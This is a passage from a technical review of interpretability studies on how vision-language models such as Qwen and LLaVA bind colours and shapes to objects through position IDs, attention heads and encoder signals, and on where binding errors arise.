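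The researchers replaced the sphere's image tokens with those of a cone from another picture and asked what the cone contained. The model favoured item P, even though the cone was not the colour mentioned in the text. It must therefore have linked the object in that place to item P while processing the text, rather than comparing the colours again when it reached the question.

Replacing the letter's vector changed the answer to the new letter, as expected, but replacing the colour word's vector made almost no difference. The second result fits the hypothesis, because the new colour word would have the same ID as the old one, but it would also occur if the model no longer needed the colour words at that point.

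The two solids were always in the same two places, so the shared ID could just encode an object's location. Work by Assouel and colleagues on scene descriptions suggests that models do use location this way.

### One prompt, three kinds of attention head

Assouel and colleagues examined the internal processing of models during the sentence-completion task described earlier. Suppose the picture shows a red square on the left, a blue circle in the middle and a green triangle on the right, and the prompt ends with "a red square, a blue circle and a". The model should continue with "green triangle".

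Each language layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the token that is receiving information, and a key vector and a value vector for every token that can supply it. The more closely a token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the head's output. In Qwen2-VL, an open model with 28 language layers, Assouel and colleagues identified heads that complete the description in three stages:

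1. **ID retrieval (layers 12 to 16).** At the words "red square", these heads find the patches that match the description and bring back a vector that means "left". At "blue circle" they bring back "middle". Assouel and colleagues call these vectors position IDs. A position ID marks an object by its place in the image and contains nothing about its colour or shape.
2. **ID selection (layers 18 and 19).** At the final "a", these heads use the IDs of the objects already named to work out the ID of the missing one, "right".
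3. **Feature retrieval (layers 20 to 27).** Still at the final "a", these heads use "right" as a query, find the patches whose keys contain that ID, and bring back "green" and "triangle".

In this account, the features "green" and "triangle" come from the same place and the position ID connects them, so the language layers never have to match the two directly.

Representational similarity analysis supports the order of the stages. Assouel and colleagues compared the model's vectors with two hypothetical codes, one for position only and one for colour and shape only. At the tokens that describe a named object, the match with position was strongest in layers 14 to 17. At the final token, the missing object's position was clearest in layers 18 to 21, and its colour and shape in layers 23 to 26.

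The heads' attention in an earlier version of the paper also fits this account. The feature retrieval heads attended mostly to the patches of the object about to be described, while the heads that compute its position attended mostly to the words for the previously described object. Attending to the previous object makes sense if the model lists objects in a regular order and only needs the next position. But finding the one object missing from a shuffled list requires the IDs of all the others, and the attention pattern doesn't show how the heads do that.

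### Separating the stages by patching

To test whether the model uses these vectors, Assouel and colleagues applied activation patching, replacing the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output for a second picture. For simplicity, each picture had only two objects. For example, if the picture shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the prompt is "In this image there is a red square and a", the correct next word is "blue".

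| Stage | Second picture | Where the patch goes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | Same objects, places exchanged | The words "red square" | "red" |
| ID selection | Same objects, places exchanged | The final "a" | "red" |
| Feature retrieval | Green circle instead of the blue one, same places | The final "a" | "green" |

In the second picture for ID retrieval, the red square is on the right. A head that retrieves its position therefore outputs "right", and the patch inserts this into the run on the first picture. The object on the right then counts as already named, so the later heads select "left". They attend to that position in the first picture, where the red square is, and the model repeats "red". Patching a head that outputs only colours or shapes would not cause this repetition, because the words "red square" refer to a red square in both pictures.

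The same exchange isolates ID selection when the patch is applied at the final "a". The missing object is the blue circle in both pictures and only its position differs, so a head that outputs its features would still contribute "blue". The test for feature retrieval keeps the positions the same and changes the colour, so a patch from a position head has no effect.

The researchers measured the effect of each patch from the model's logits, which are the scores it gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. If a is the original answer and a* the predicted one, the patching score is

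s = (M*[a*] − M*[a]) − (M[a*] − M[a])

where M stands for the logits of the ordinary run and M* for those of the patched run. For example, suppose the ordinary run gives "blue" 15 and "red" 10, and the patched run gives "blue" 13 and "red" 12. The score is (12 − 13) − (10 − 15) = 4. The patch has moved the model most of the way towards "red", but the model would still answer "blue".

The three kinds of head are in the layers listed above, based on scores averaged over 50 examples per condition. Single heads often have weak effects, particularly in the first stage. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model, the best feature retrieval head scores about 3.5 and the best ID retrieval head only about 0.16. Either many heads contribute to retrieving IDs, or the information also reaches the later layers by other routes. Testing the whole mechanism requires changing many heads together.

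### Editing the position IDs

Assouel and colleagues did this with the photorealistic scenes of two coloured animals. They estimated the IDs for "left" and "right" by averaging each head's output over many images, and then changed one into the other:

new output = old output + α × (target ID − original ID)

The number α sets the strength of the edit. If the prompt has already mentioned the red dolphin on the left, changing the selected ID from "right" to "left" should make the model describe the red dolphin again. For the feature retrieval heads, the researchers edited the queries, because these heads use the ID to search for patches.

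The edits produced the predicted answer more than 79% of the time at each of the three stages in all seven models: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried many combinations of α and number of heads and reported the best. Still, 79% is well above the roughly 50% of cases in which merely erasing the position might make the model name the wrong animal. The edit also contains no information about colours or animals.

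The feature retrieval heads can find a patch by its ID only if the patch's key contains one. In another experiment, Assouel and colleagues asked models for the colour of a particular shape and swapped the IDs in the keys of two objects' patches. The models then reported the other object's colour. The final paper shows this for six models. In the earlier version, which tested Qwen2-VL on scenes of four objects, the swap worked 93% to 99% of the time in layers 21 to 28 (counting from 1), but much less often in earlier layers. This agrees with the patching results, because the model uses the keys to fetch features in those later layers. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces most of the information about the objects' order to the vision encoder.

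Many models also add a position encoding to the keys by design. The researchers edited the keys before this step, so the effect comes from information the model learned to put in the patch tokens.

The same IDs work in other tasks. Assouel and colleagues asked questions such as "What is the colour of the object directly above the red square?" and added the ID of the correct location, which they had estimated from the description task. Accuracy rose in the five models that had room to improve, which shows that the heads use the same code for location in both tasks. It doesn't show that the models became better at spatial reasoning, because the edit effectively gives them the location of the answer.

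For ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which ID a model will give each object, so the researchers assumed that the order in which the model lists the objects reflects their IDs. They averaged the output of the ID selection heads at the point where the model names its first object, then inserted this average into runs on other photographs at the point where the model would name its second. They predicted that the model would repeat the first object, and the LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL models they tested often did. This experiment is weaker evidence for a spatial code than the ones with drawn or rendered scenes, because an object's position in the list does not necessarily correspond to its position in the image.

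The heads also matter for counting. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to list the coloured shapes in a picture and give the total, switching off the 250 heads with the highest patching scores, out of 2,560, reduced its accuracy to zero. Switching off the 500 lowest-scoring heads left accuracy close to 70%. But the lowest-scoring heads may do little in any task, and losing 250 active heads might stop the model from writing any sensible list. Switching off heads that are equally active in some unrelated task would be a more informative comparison.

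### Relative and absolute position

A position ID could encode an object's absolute position, such as the centre of the image, or its position relative to other objects, such as the lower right of a group. To find out which, Assouel and colleagues arranged groups of four objects in 2 × 2 squares and placed them in different corners of a 3 × 3 grid, so that one object was always in the centre cell. That object is at the lower right of a group in the upper-left corner, and at the upper left of a group in the lower-right corner. Its ID would be the same in both cases if the code were absolute, and different if it were relative.

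In the Qwen models, the vectors at the final token clearly matched relative position better. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA models. Idefics2, a model from a third family, resembled the Qwen models.

A patching experiment tested whether the model interpreted the selected ID as an absolute or a relative position. The researchers saved the ID from one picture, where the missing object was in the centre cell, and inserted it into a run on a second picture, where the group was in a different corner. The prompt for the second picture left two objects unnamed. One was in the centre cell, and the other had the same place within its group as the missing object in the first picture. The model would name the centre object if it interpreted the ID as absolute and the other object if it interpreted the ID as relative. The results agreed with the similarity analysis.

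Assouel and colleagues suggest that the families may differ because LLaVA encodes positions differently or because it was trained on much less data. A relative code requires more processing than an absolute one, since a patch's absolute position is available from the start, but encoding "lower right of the group" also requires the locations of the other objects. The results for Qwen are therefore good evidence that position IDs are more than copies of the built-in position encoding.

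### Spatial IDs in the words of a question

The first of the three stages moves an object's location from the image to the words that name it. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found evidence of the same transfer with a different kind of question, such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" They ran each model on a photograph and on its mirror image, and replaced some of the vectors from the first run with those from the second. They measured the effect as

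shift = (P(original) − P(patched)) / (P(original) − P(mirrored))

where P is the log-probability of the answer that is correct for the original photograph. The shift is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the model responds as though the whole photograph were mirrored.

Replacing the image tokens had a strong effect in the early layers that faded in later ones. Replacing the text tokens had more effect in later layers. Replacing only the words for the two objects, such as "dog" and "cat", had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. This suggests that location information moves from the image tokens to those words and then to the rest of the text.

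As a control, Kang and colleagues changed the photograph's colours instead of mirroring it, and the shifts became extremely noisy. This is expected, because new colours barely change the answer to a question about left and right, which leaves the denominator close to zero. We can therefore learn little from the control.

The researchers extracted the location from the words much as Feng and Steinhardt extracted binding IDs. They placed rendered objects in each of the 16 cells of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the vector for the object's name, φ(o, i, j), where o is the object and (i, j) is its cell. Subtracting the object's average over all cells removes what the vector contains about the object itself, and averaging over objects gives the spatial ID:

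Δ(i, j) = average over o of [φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o)]

When Kang and colleagues plotted the IDs along a horizontal and a vertical direction, the IDs formed a rough grid. The words "left" and "right" each lay nearer to the IDs from the matching side.

In 11 models, adding spatial IDs chosen to reverse the answer changed which of the two options the model favoured on a median of 64.6% of questions about photographs, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The result for random vectors suggests that edits of this size also disturb the models in other ways, so the difference between the two figures measures the effect of the IDs better than the 64.6% alone. Moving an object's ID further from the other object's also made the answer "far" more likely than "near". In the two models examined for errors, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, wrong answers tended to occur when the spatial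 IDs did not match the objects' true positions.

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen2 model on synthetic images, rewarding it for producing the right spatial ID in one middle layer. After 3,200 steps, it answered 91% of the questions about photographs correctly, compared with 85% after ordinary training on the same synthetic images.

The spatial IDs have only two dimensions, with no separate one for depth. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the edits that shift the answer between "above" and "below" also shift it between "in front" and "behind". Objects higher up in a photograph are often further away, so the model may have learned to treat height as a sign of distance.

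In the mirror experiment, Kang and colleagues found that the image tokens stop mattering after the middle layers. This seems to conflict with the three-stage account, in which the model returns to the image in layers 20 to 27. But a model can answer "left" or "right" using only the objects' locations, which the word tokens already contain by then, while answering "green" requires a colour that none of the word tokens contain, so the model has to use the image patches again.

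It is less clear how spatial IDs relate to the relative code in the Qwen models. Kang and colleagues derive a formula in which a spatial ID is a fixed linear function of the patch's position encoding, which would make the ID absolute. The formula fits the measured IDs well (R² of about 0.85 or more). But their images contained pairs of objects, and an object on the far left of the grid is usually also to the left of its partner. Unlike the shifted 2 × 2 groups, these images therefore don't separate an absolute code from a relative one.

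### Putting the question before the image

In these language models, a token can receive information only from earlier tokens in the sequence. Many vision-language models place the image first, so the question can't change the image tokens, only what the model takes from them. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* examines the opposite order in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The results below are for the Qwen model.

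The researchers first trained probes to detect from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. When a question such as "What shape is left of the green square?" came before the image, accuracy started near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. It stayed near 50% in every layer when there was no text before the image, or when the text described all the objects or absent ones. The question therefore adds a mark to the relevant object. Unlike a position ID, this mark encodes the object's relevance to the question, regardless of its location.

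Adding the mark to other objects changed the model's answers. In a picture with one green shape, for instance, the researchers added the mark to a blue cross and asked how many green shapes there were. A successful edit changes the answer from "one" to "two". Edits succeeded about 60% of the time for counting questions and nearly always for yes-or-no and spatial questions, while adding random vectors worked less often. A mark extracted from one type of question usually worked for the others, and marks from drawn shapes also worked in photographs.

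In later layers, the question also changes how strongly the image tokens encode colour and shape. The researchers measured this using a direction for each attribute. For red, for example, this was the average vector of all red objects minus the average of all objects. Telling the model to focus on colour increased each object's component along its own colour direction and had little effect on shape, while telling it to focus on shape did the reverse. When the question singled out one object by its location, that object's colour and shape components both increased, while those for attributes absent from the picture changed little.

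To test whether this strengthening affects the answer, the researchers froze the relevant object's image tokens from a chosen layer onwards, so that later layers could not modify them. They compared the logits for that object's colour and for the colour of another object in the scene. Freezing reduced the correct colour's lead whichever layer it started from, even in the last layers, though a smaller lead does not necessarily make the answer wrong. Freezing also blocks every other change those layers make to the tokens, so the experiment shows that late processing of the object helps but does not prove that the stronger colour is the reason.

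### Using different languages for the text and the question

If binding IDs are as abstract as Feng and Steinhardt propose, the language of the text should not affect binding. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* tests this with the Shapes task. The text that assigns letters to coloured objects and the question about a shape are in either the same language or different ones, while the picture and the correct letter stay the same.

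Besides accuracy, the study reports a margin, which is the average difference in log-probability between the correct letter and the other object's letter. These are some of the results for a version of LLaVA-OneVision and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Text | Question | LLaVA, correct | LLaVA, margin | Qwen, correct | Qwen, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 99.5% | 5.45 | 100% | 5.85 |
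| Mandarin | Mandarin | 98.5% | 4.95 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 97.5% | 4.55 | 97.5% | 4.43 |
| English | Arabic | 94.0% | 3.40 | 100% | 6.67 |
| Mandarin | Arabic | 90.0% | 2.80 | 100% | 4.85 |
| Arabic | Mandarin | 90.5% | 2.85 | 95.0% | 3.76 |

LLaVA does clearly worse when distant languages are mixed. A margin of 5.45 corresponds to odds of about 230 to 1 in favour of the correct letter, and a margin of 2.80 to about 16 to 1. The margin never fell below 5 within the Germanic languages or within the Romance languages. The model does well in Mandarin alone and in Arabic alone, so it can handle the words of each language but has difficulty connecting the two languages.

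Tokenisation may explain part of the weakness in Arabic. The Arabic prompts needed 27.6% more tokens than the English ones, and 12% exceeded the model's limit and had their ends cut off. The study attributes a drop of 2.55 in the margin to this, but in its table the Arabic margin is only 0.90 below the English one.

The researchers also exchanged the two objects' vectors at one layer at a time and measured how much the correct letter's score dropped. The drop peaked around layer 15 with one language, but with two it was smaller and peaked around layer 20. The later peak suggests that the model needs extra layers to connect words from different languages. The smaller drop adds little evidence, because a perfect exchange would lower the correct letter's score to the other letter's, a drop equal to the margin between them.

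Mixing languages does not generally hurt Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its largest margin is for English text with an Arabic question, and its smallest is for Mandarin alone. Mandarin and Arabic still tend to give it lower margins, and Arabic text lowers its accuracy to 95% when the question is in another language. The fragility in the study's title therefore applies mostly to the LLaVA model, and a model of similar size can bind across languages almost perfectly.

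## Whether binding errors begin in the vision encoder or in the language layers

If a model is shown a red square and a blue circle and reports a blue square, the vision encoder may have produced tokens that no longer contain the pairing of color and shape, or the language layers may have failed to retrieve it from tokens that do. Editing a model's position IDs makes it describe the wrong object. This proves that a fault in the language layers can cause a binding error, but not that such faults cause the errors models make without this intervention.

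### What each account predicts

If the encoder has completely lost track of which colour belongs to which object, a picture and its colour-swapped version produce the same tokens, and neither the language layers nor any probe can tell them apart. If the language layers are at fault, a probe on the image tokens should succeed on the same pictures where the model fails. The two explanations also imply different fixes.

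| Test | If the encoder loses the pairing | If the language layers fail to retrieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the image tokens on failed trials | Probe fails too | Probe succeeds |
| Retrain only the language layers | No gain on new scenes | Fewer errors |
| Give the language layers the object's location | No gain | Fewer errors |
| Swap in a better encoder | Fewer errors | Little change |

The probe has to succeed on the trials the model fails, which is a stricter condition than high average accuracy. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a probe answers 95%. The probe could be wrong on half of the questions the model misses or on none of them, and the averages would be the same. Most of the studies below compare averages.

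A successful probe can also rely on information that the model doesn't use. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked for the direction that represents each colour in the image tokens that reach the language model. They obtained one set of directions by training probes to detect colours and another by averaging the tokens of objects of each colour. They then edited the tokens of photographs, for example by replacing each token's "red" component with an equal amount of "blue". Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the new colour 84.7% of the time when the edits used the averaged directions, but only 3.7% when they used the probes' directions.

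The answer may also differ between contrastive models like CLIP and generative models. LABCLIP's success suggests that much of CLIP's failure comes from how it matches the image vector to the caption vector, a step that generative models don't have. Generative models use the patch tokens, and Huang and colleagues found that these contained most of the binding information in DINOv2. Even a generative model that uses CLIP's encoder can therefore fail for a different reason than CLIP does.

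### Photographs that CLIP confuses

In 2024, researchers mainly suspected that binding errors began in the vision encoder. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of photographs to which CLIP gives nearly the same vector but DINOv2 gives clearly different ones. They wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right, how many of an animal's eyes are visible, or whether a truck's door is open. Generative models often answered wrongly and tended to struggle with the same kinds of detail as CLIP. Tong and colleagues concluded that the models inherit weaknesses from their encoder.

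This is weaker evidence about binding than about vision in general. A model can miscount an animal's eyes without attaching any feature to the wrong object. The selection also relied on CLIP's single image vector, which models such as LLaVA don't use. Michalkiewicz and colleagues' comparison of readouts on SigLIP shows that two photographs can have nearly equal image vectors but quite different patch tokens. If some details are small or rare, CLIP and a language model could both fail on them for separate reasons.

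### Where the language layers get an object's position

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* offers a more direct argument for the encoder. It investigates where the position information that language layers use to look up objects comes from. Its main images show three coloured squares, shapes or everyday objects in a row or column, and the model completes a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is".

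The researchers first trained linear probes on the image tokens, before any language layer had processed them, to classify an object's tokens as left, middle or right. The probes were nearly perfect on new images. They also classified whole strips of the empty background by position, labelling the tokens above and below the left-hand square "left". The encoder had therefore spread information about the layout well beyond the objects.

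To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers swapped tokens between two pictures. Suppose one picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and another shows blue, green and red. The researchers replaced the left strip of the first picture with the right strip of the second, which also contains a red square. They then replaced the right strip of the first with the left strip of the second, which also contains a blue square. The colours in each place remained the same, but the tokens on the left now came from the right of a picture, and vice versa. When asked for the colour to the left of the green square, the model switched from "red" to "blue", so it had followed the layout information from the encoder rather than the tokens' place in the sequence. Swapping only the squares' tokens, without the background, did not reliably change the answer.

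The researchers then removed the encoder's layout information. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image.

| Model | Squares, intact | Squares, layout removed | Objects, intact | Objects, layout removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% | 60% | 100% | 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 62% | 96% | 19% |
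| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 57% | 99% | 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% | 41% | 63% | 42% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The models still beat chance on the squares, so the language layers must be able to work out some of the layout themselves. Patching supports this, because once the encoder's information is gone, exchanging the squares' tokens does change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. This backup performs worse than the encoder's signal, though part of the drop may come from the artificial input, since no real image produces this combination of tokens.

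Pixtral is an exception, because it appears to work out positions almost entirely in its language layers. Exchanging strips changes its answers only in language layers 8 to 17, where its backup also operates, and removing the layout raised its score on the coloured shapes from 55% to 78%. Pixtral is also by far the least accurate of the models on these simple pictures. This fits the idea that a good layout signal from the encoder prevents errors, but Pixtral is only one model and differs from the others in many other ways.

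These experiments trace the information behind correct answers, because the researchers patched only examples that the model had answered correctly. Qwen2-VL-7B also made almost no errors on the intact pictures. Even if the encoder supplies most of the position information, most errors could still arise in the language layers, which may use accurate information incorrectly.

### Strengthening the signal on failed photographs

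The researchers examined failures on photographs from COCO, with questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They added the probes' directions, scaled by a strength α, to all the image tokens to try to amplify the layout information. This corrected 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 9.6% and 13.1% for random directions.

Those percentages are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best α for each photograph after checking which value corrected the answer. When they chose one α on some failures and tested it on others, the edit corrected 33 of 114 failures across the two models, or 29%. Random directions corrected 16, or 14%. The accuracies in the paper also do not subtract any correct answers that the edit made wrong. For instance, the 82% reported for Qwen2-VL-2B equals the original 60% plus 54.5% of the remaining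 40%.

There is a further difficulty with calling this amplification. As the paper describes the edit, every image token receives the same addition c. The difference between a token x on the left and a token y on the right then stays as it was:

(x + c) − (y + c) = x − y

The edit doesn't make left and right more distinct at the point where the researchers apply it, but it may still help because later layers rescale the tokens and process them nonlinearly. Directions trained on left and right also corrected failures about above and below almost as often as directions trained on above and below (33% versus 35%). The researchers attribute this to a shared code for order, but a more general effect on the tokens would produce the same result. The experiment shows that changing the encoder's output can repair some failures, but it is weak evidence that a faint layout signal caused them.

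*Beyond Semantics* (2025) places a similar fault at the point where the encoder's output enters the language model. It proposes that the image token vectors have such large norms that they overwhelm the position signals attention relies on. Rescaling the tokens improved spatial reasoning without harming recognition. If the proposal is right, the fault could come from a mismatch in scale between the encoder and the language model, even if neither has lost any information. The finding concerns spatial questions, but a model that looks up objects by position would presumably also mix up their attributes if the position signal were too weak.

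### Models that answer worse than their own encoders

The argument that binding errors begin in the language layers relies on comparing a model's answers with a direct readout of its encoder. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on six tasks that depend mainly on vision. In one, the model must choose which of four points in a second picture, labelled A to D, corresponds to a marked point in the first. The direct readout does this without language, by comparing the encoder's vector at the marked point with its vectors at the four candidates and picking the most similar. Generative models often performed at chance on these tasks even though their encoders' vectors contained the answer.

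Fu and colleagues considered three explanations. If the language layers gradually destroyed the visual information, probes should do worse in later layers, but probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder. If the wording of the question caused the errors, a better prompt should fix them, but training a set of vectors to place before the question helped only somewhat. The remaining explanation was that the language model fails to use the information it has. Training the language model gave the largest improvement. It also did the most to direct attention to the image and to reduce the models' tendency to favour particular answer letters. That tendency resembled the pattern of answers they gave without any picture.

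None of this tests attribute binding. The readout's task is also easier than the language model's, because the researchers supply the four locations and the correct operation. The language model has to find the letters in the picture, connect each with a point and work out what "corresponds" means. Even so, the result shows that a wrong answer about an image doesn't always mean the visual information is missing.

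*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for visual questions more generally. It uses the attention of deep layers to find the part of the image that contains the evidence, then masks other parts. This raised the accuracy of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training. Their attention had evidently picked out useful evidence that their answers did not reflect. Masking also removes competing objects, so a gain on a binding question could come from better use of the evidence or from the absence of those objects.

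### Position IDs when objects share features

Assouel and colleagues connect binding errors to particular steps in the language layers. They again used the sentence-completion task, with its scenes of high and low feature overlap, and examined the model's vectors. When overlap was high, the vectors at the words describing the objects already named matched those objects' positions less closely, and the vector at the final token matched the missing object's position less closely. The problem therefore appears by the time the model first matches a description such as "red square" to a place in the image.

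The weaker match at the final token could mean that the position IDs are blurred, pointing partly to one object and partly to another. Or the IDs could be sharp but point to the wrong object on some trials, which would also lower the correlation across trials. In that case, the weaker match would be little more than another measure of the errors.

In the patching experiments, the researchers averaged the model's vectors for each grid position over low-overlap scenes with the missing object in that position. They then substituted this average into runs on high-overlap scenes with the missing object in the same position. In the earlier version of the paper, they replaced the final token's whole vector at layer 18 of Qwen2-VL-7B. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they replaced only the output of the ID selection heads, in four other models.

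| Model | Low overlap | High overlap | High overlap, patched | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 3 × 3 grid, whole vector | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4 × 4 grid, whole vector | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, selection heads | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, selection heads | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, selection heads | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
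| LLaVA-1.5-7B, selection heads | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |

According to the earlier version, patching recovers about half of the gap. That is right for Qwen2-VL-7B, but among the four models in the published version it holds only for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. One reason may be that the whole vector carries the position by every available route, while the selected heads carry it by only some of them. Assouel and colleagues suggest another reason for the small gain in LLaVA-1.5-7B: its position IDs are imprecise even in low-overlap scenes.

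The patch contains the location of the right answer, so it should help whenever the model has selected the wrong place, whatever the cause. It would be useful to know how much it helps on failed low-overlap trials, because if the gain there were just as large, the repair would be weak evidence about feature overlap in particular.

The repair does show that the image tokens were good enough on the trials it corrected. The patch provides a location but no information about the colours and shapes in the scene, so the model must have taken those from the image tokens. If the encoder had mixed the object's features with its neighbour's beyond recovery, the right location would not have helped. This applies to a minority of the errors, since the net reduction ranges from 6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors to 45% of Qwen2-VL-7B's on the 3 × 3 grid. The remaining errors may come from the later step that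 fetches the features or from the encoder, or the patch may have been too weak to correct them. Assouel and colleagues wrote in the earlier version that it was unclear why shared features degrade the position IDs.

### Similar codes for objects that share a feature

Binding errors may come from the way the models represent objects. Haputhanthri and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of a single coloured letter, combining four colours with four letters and placing each combination in 81 positions. They averaged the vectors for each of the 16 combinations and measured how similar the averages were. They then compared the results with the predictions of a compositional code and a conjunctive code. A compositional code gives moderately similar vectors to objects that share a feature. Under a conjunctive code, like the object code in the first section, these objects are no more similar than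 objects that share nothing.

The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional prediction and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The two predictions correlate with each other because both give each object a similarity of 1 with itself. If objects that share one feature have a similarity of 0.5, that correlation is also 0.63. A purely compositional code would therefore produce about the same figure, so the 0.63 is not evidence of a partly conjunctive code. LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma-3-12B (0.62 against 0.46) also came closer to the compositional prediction.

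A picture with one object gives the model no chance to make a binding error, so this result describes the code but doesn't explain the errors. Haputhanthri and colleagues also examined attention in scenes of 50 letters, which contained one target and three equally large groups of distractors that shared the target's colour, its shape or neither. Qwen2.5-VL-7B directed most of its attention to the distractors that shared a feature with the target, and the researchers conclude that this interference causes binding errors. But a system searching sensibly for a green T would also concentrate on green letters and Ts. Linking the attention to the errors would require evidence that these distractors receive more attention on failed trials than on successful ones.

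Savietto and colleagues found the same kind of code in the encoder's output, after the projector has converted it for the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the vectors for two objects were more similar if the objects shared a colour or shape than if they shared neither. The similarity hardly depended on which colour or shape they shared. Replacing the vector for one coloured shape with another's changed the models' answers. In Qwen, 78.1% of these edits added the new object to the answer, removed the old one and left a third object unchanged. The figure was 75.3% for Gemma and 35.9% for InternVL.

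The researchers then tested whether the similarities predict errors. The models had to say whether a particular shape, such as a purple heart, was present in pictures of 2 to 40 coloured shapes. The researchers grouped the pictures by the similarity between the target and the distractor most like it. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. The models both missed present targets and reported absent ones, so a general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain the result.

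These correlations probably overstate the link because they compare group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual pictures. Crowded pictures are also more likely to contain a distractor that closely resembles the target, so the number of objects may account for part of the trend. Comparing pictures with the same number of objects would separate the two effects. Savietto and colleagues analysed only the encoder's output and point out that the language side may explain other failures.

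### Pointing at objects one by one

If similar codes interfere when a model processes many objects at once, processing them one at a time should help. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer immediately and another to list the objects before answering, writing each one's coordinates and then its shape and colour.

The training set for the search task had 2,000 scenes of 50 letters, each with at most one target. The test targets were colour-letter combinations that had not been targets in training. Both copies were nearly perfect when there was one target. When the scenes contained 2 to 50 identical targets, which should make the task easier, only the copy that pointed stayed accurate. The copy that answered at once had apparently learned a shortcut, perhaps to say "yes" whenever one letter was unlike all the others. Its failure shows that it had not learned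 to search for the target, but the failure is not a binding error.

In the counting task, the models were trained to count up to ten objects and tested on 11 to 15. The pointing copy did well, but the other copy scored 0% on the larger numbers. Poor binding is only one possible reason for this failure. A model that saw only answers up to ten in training may never produce "13", however well it separates the objects. The pointing copy can count the entries in its list.

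When the training was varied, the models did best if they wrote each object's coordinates immediately before its description, and worse if they wrote the description first or used dots instead of coordinates. This suggests that the list helps because the written location may work like a position ID, guiding the model's attention to the object before it retrieves the colour and shape. After the training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B also directed much more attention to the target and less to the distractors.

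When Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point, writes an object's coordinates, its attention in layer 19 centres on that object. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced this attention pattern with the one for an object further down the list, Molmo gave the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. Molmo therefore follows a fixed order and tracks its place in that order. In the earlier version of their paper, Assouel and colleagues found a similar order in Qwen2-VL-7B, which always listed four objects in a 2 × 2 grid from left to right and top to bottom.

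Pointing also gives evidence about where errors begin. A generative model encodes the picture once, before it writes anything, so it uses the same image tokens for the first object on the list as for the last. If a model answers correctly after pointing, its image tokens must have contained the pairings it needed. The comparison with the original model is less clear, because the training adjusted all the weights and may also have improved the encoder. Repeating the training with the encoder frozen would settle this. If pointing still removed the errors, the original tokens must have been adequate and the errors must have come from the one-step lookup.

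### Lines drawn on the picture

Another way to separate objects is to divide the image into sections with lines and labels, which improves models' performance. *Uncovering Grounding IDs* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) studied why this works and found that the objects in a section and that section's label develop related internal vectors, called grounding IDs. Swapping these vectors made the models match objects to the wrong labels, so the models use them.

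The lines might help at either stage. They change the image, so the encoder produces different tokens and may mix neighbouring objects less. They also give the language layers a label for locating objects, which reduces the need to match colours and shapes. One could separate the effects by first drawing the lines with no labels and no mention of them in the prompt, and then replacing the object tokens in a run on the original image with those from the divided image.

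### How a code in the encoder can cause an error at lookup

The evidence for the two sides is less contradictory than it looks, because an encoder can preserve every pairing and still make retrieval difficult. Suppose the vector for an object is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and that all of these are at right angles and have length 1. Each object's tokens are in a different place, so no pairing is lost. To find the red square, an attention head compares the query r + s with each object:

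| Object | Vector | Match with r + s |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | r + s | 2 |
| Red circle | r + c | 1 |
| Blue square | b + s | 1 |
| Blue circle | b + c | 0 |

If the head weights an object in proportion to e^(βm), where m is the match and β sets how selective the head is, then a target among n distractors that share one feature and k that share none receives

1 / (1 + n·e^(−β) + k·e^(−2β))

of the attention. For an invented but moderately selective head with β = 3, the results are:

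| Scene | n | k | Attention on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid, no shared features | 0 | 8 | 98% |
| 3 × 3 grid, all pairings of three colours and three shapes | 4 | 4 | 83% |
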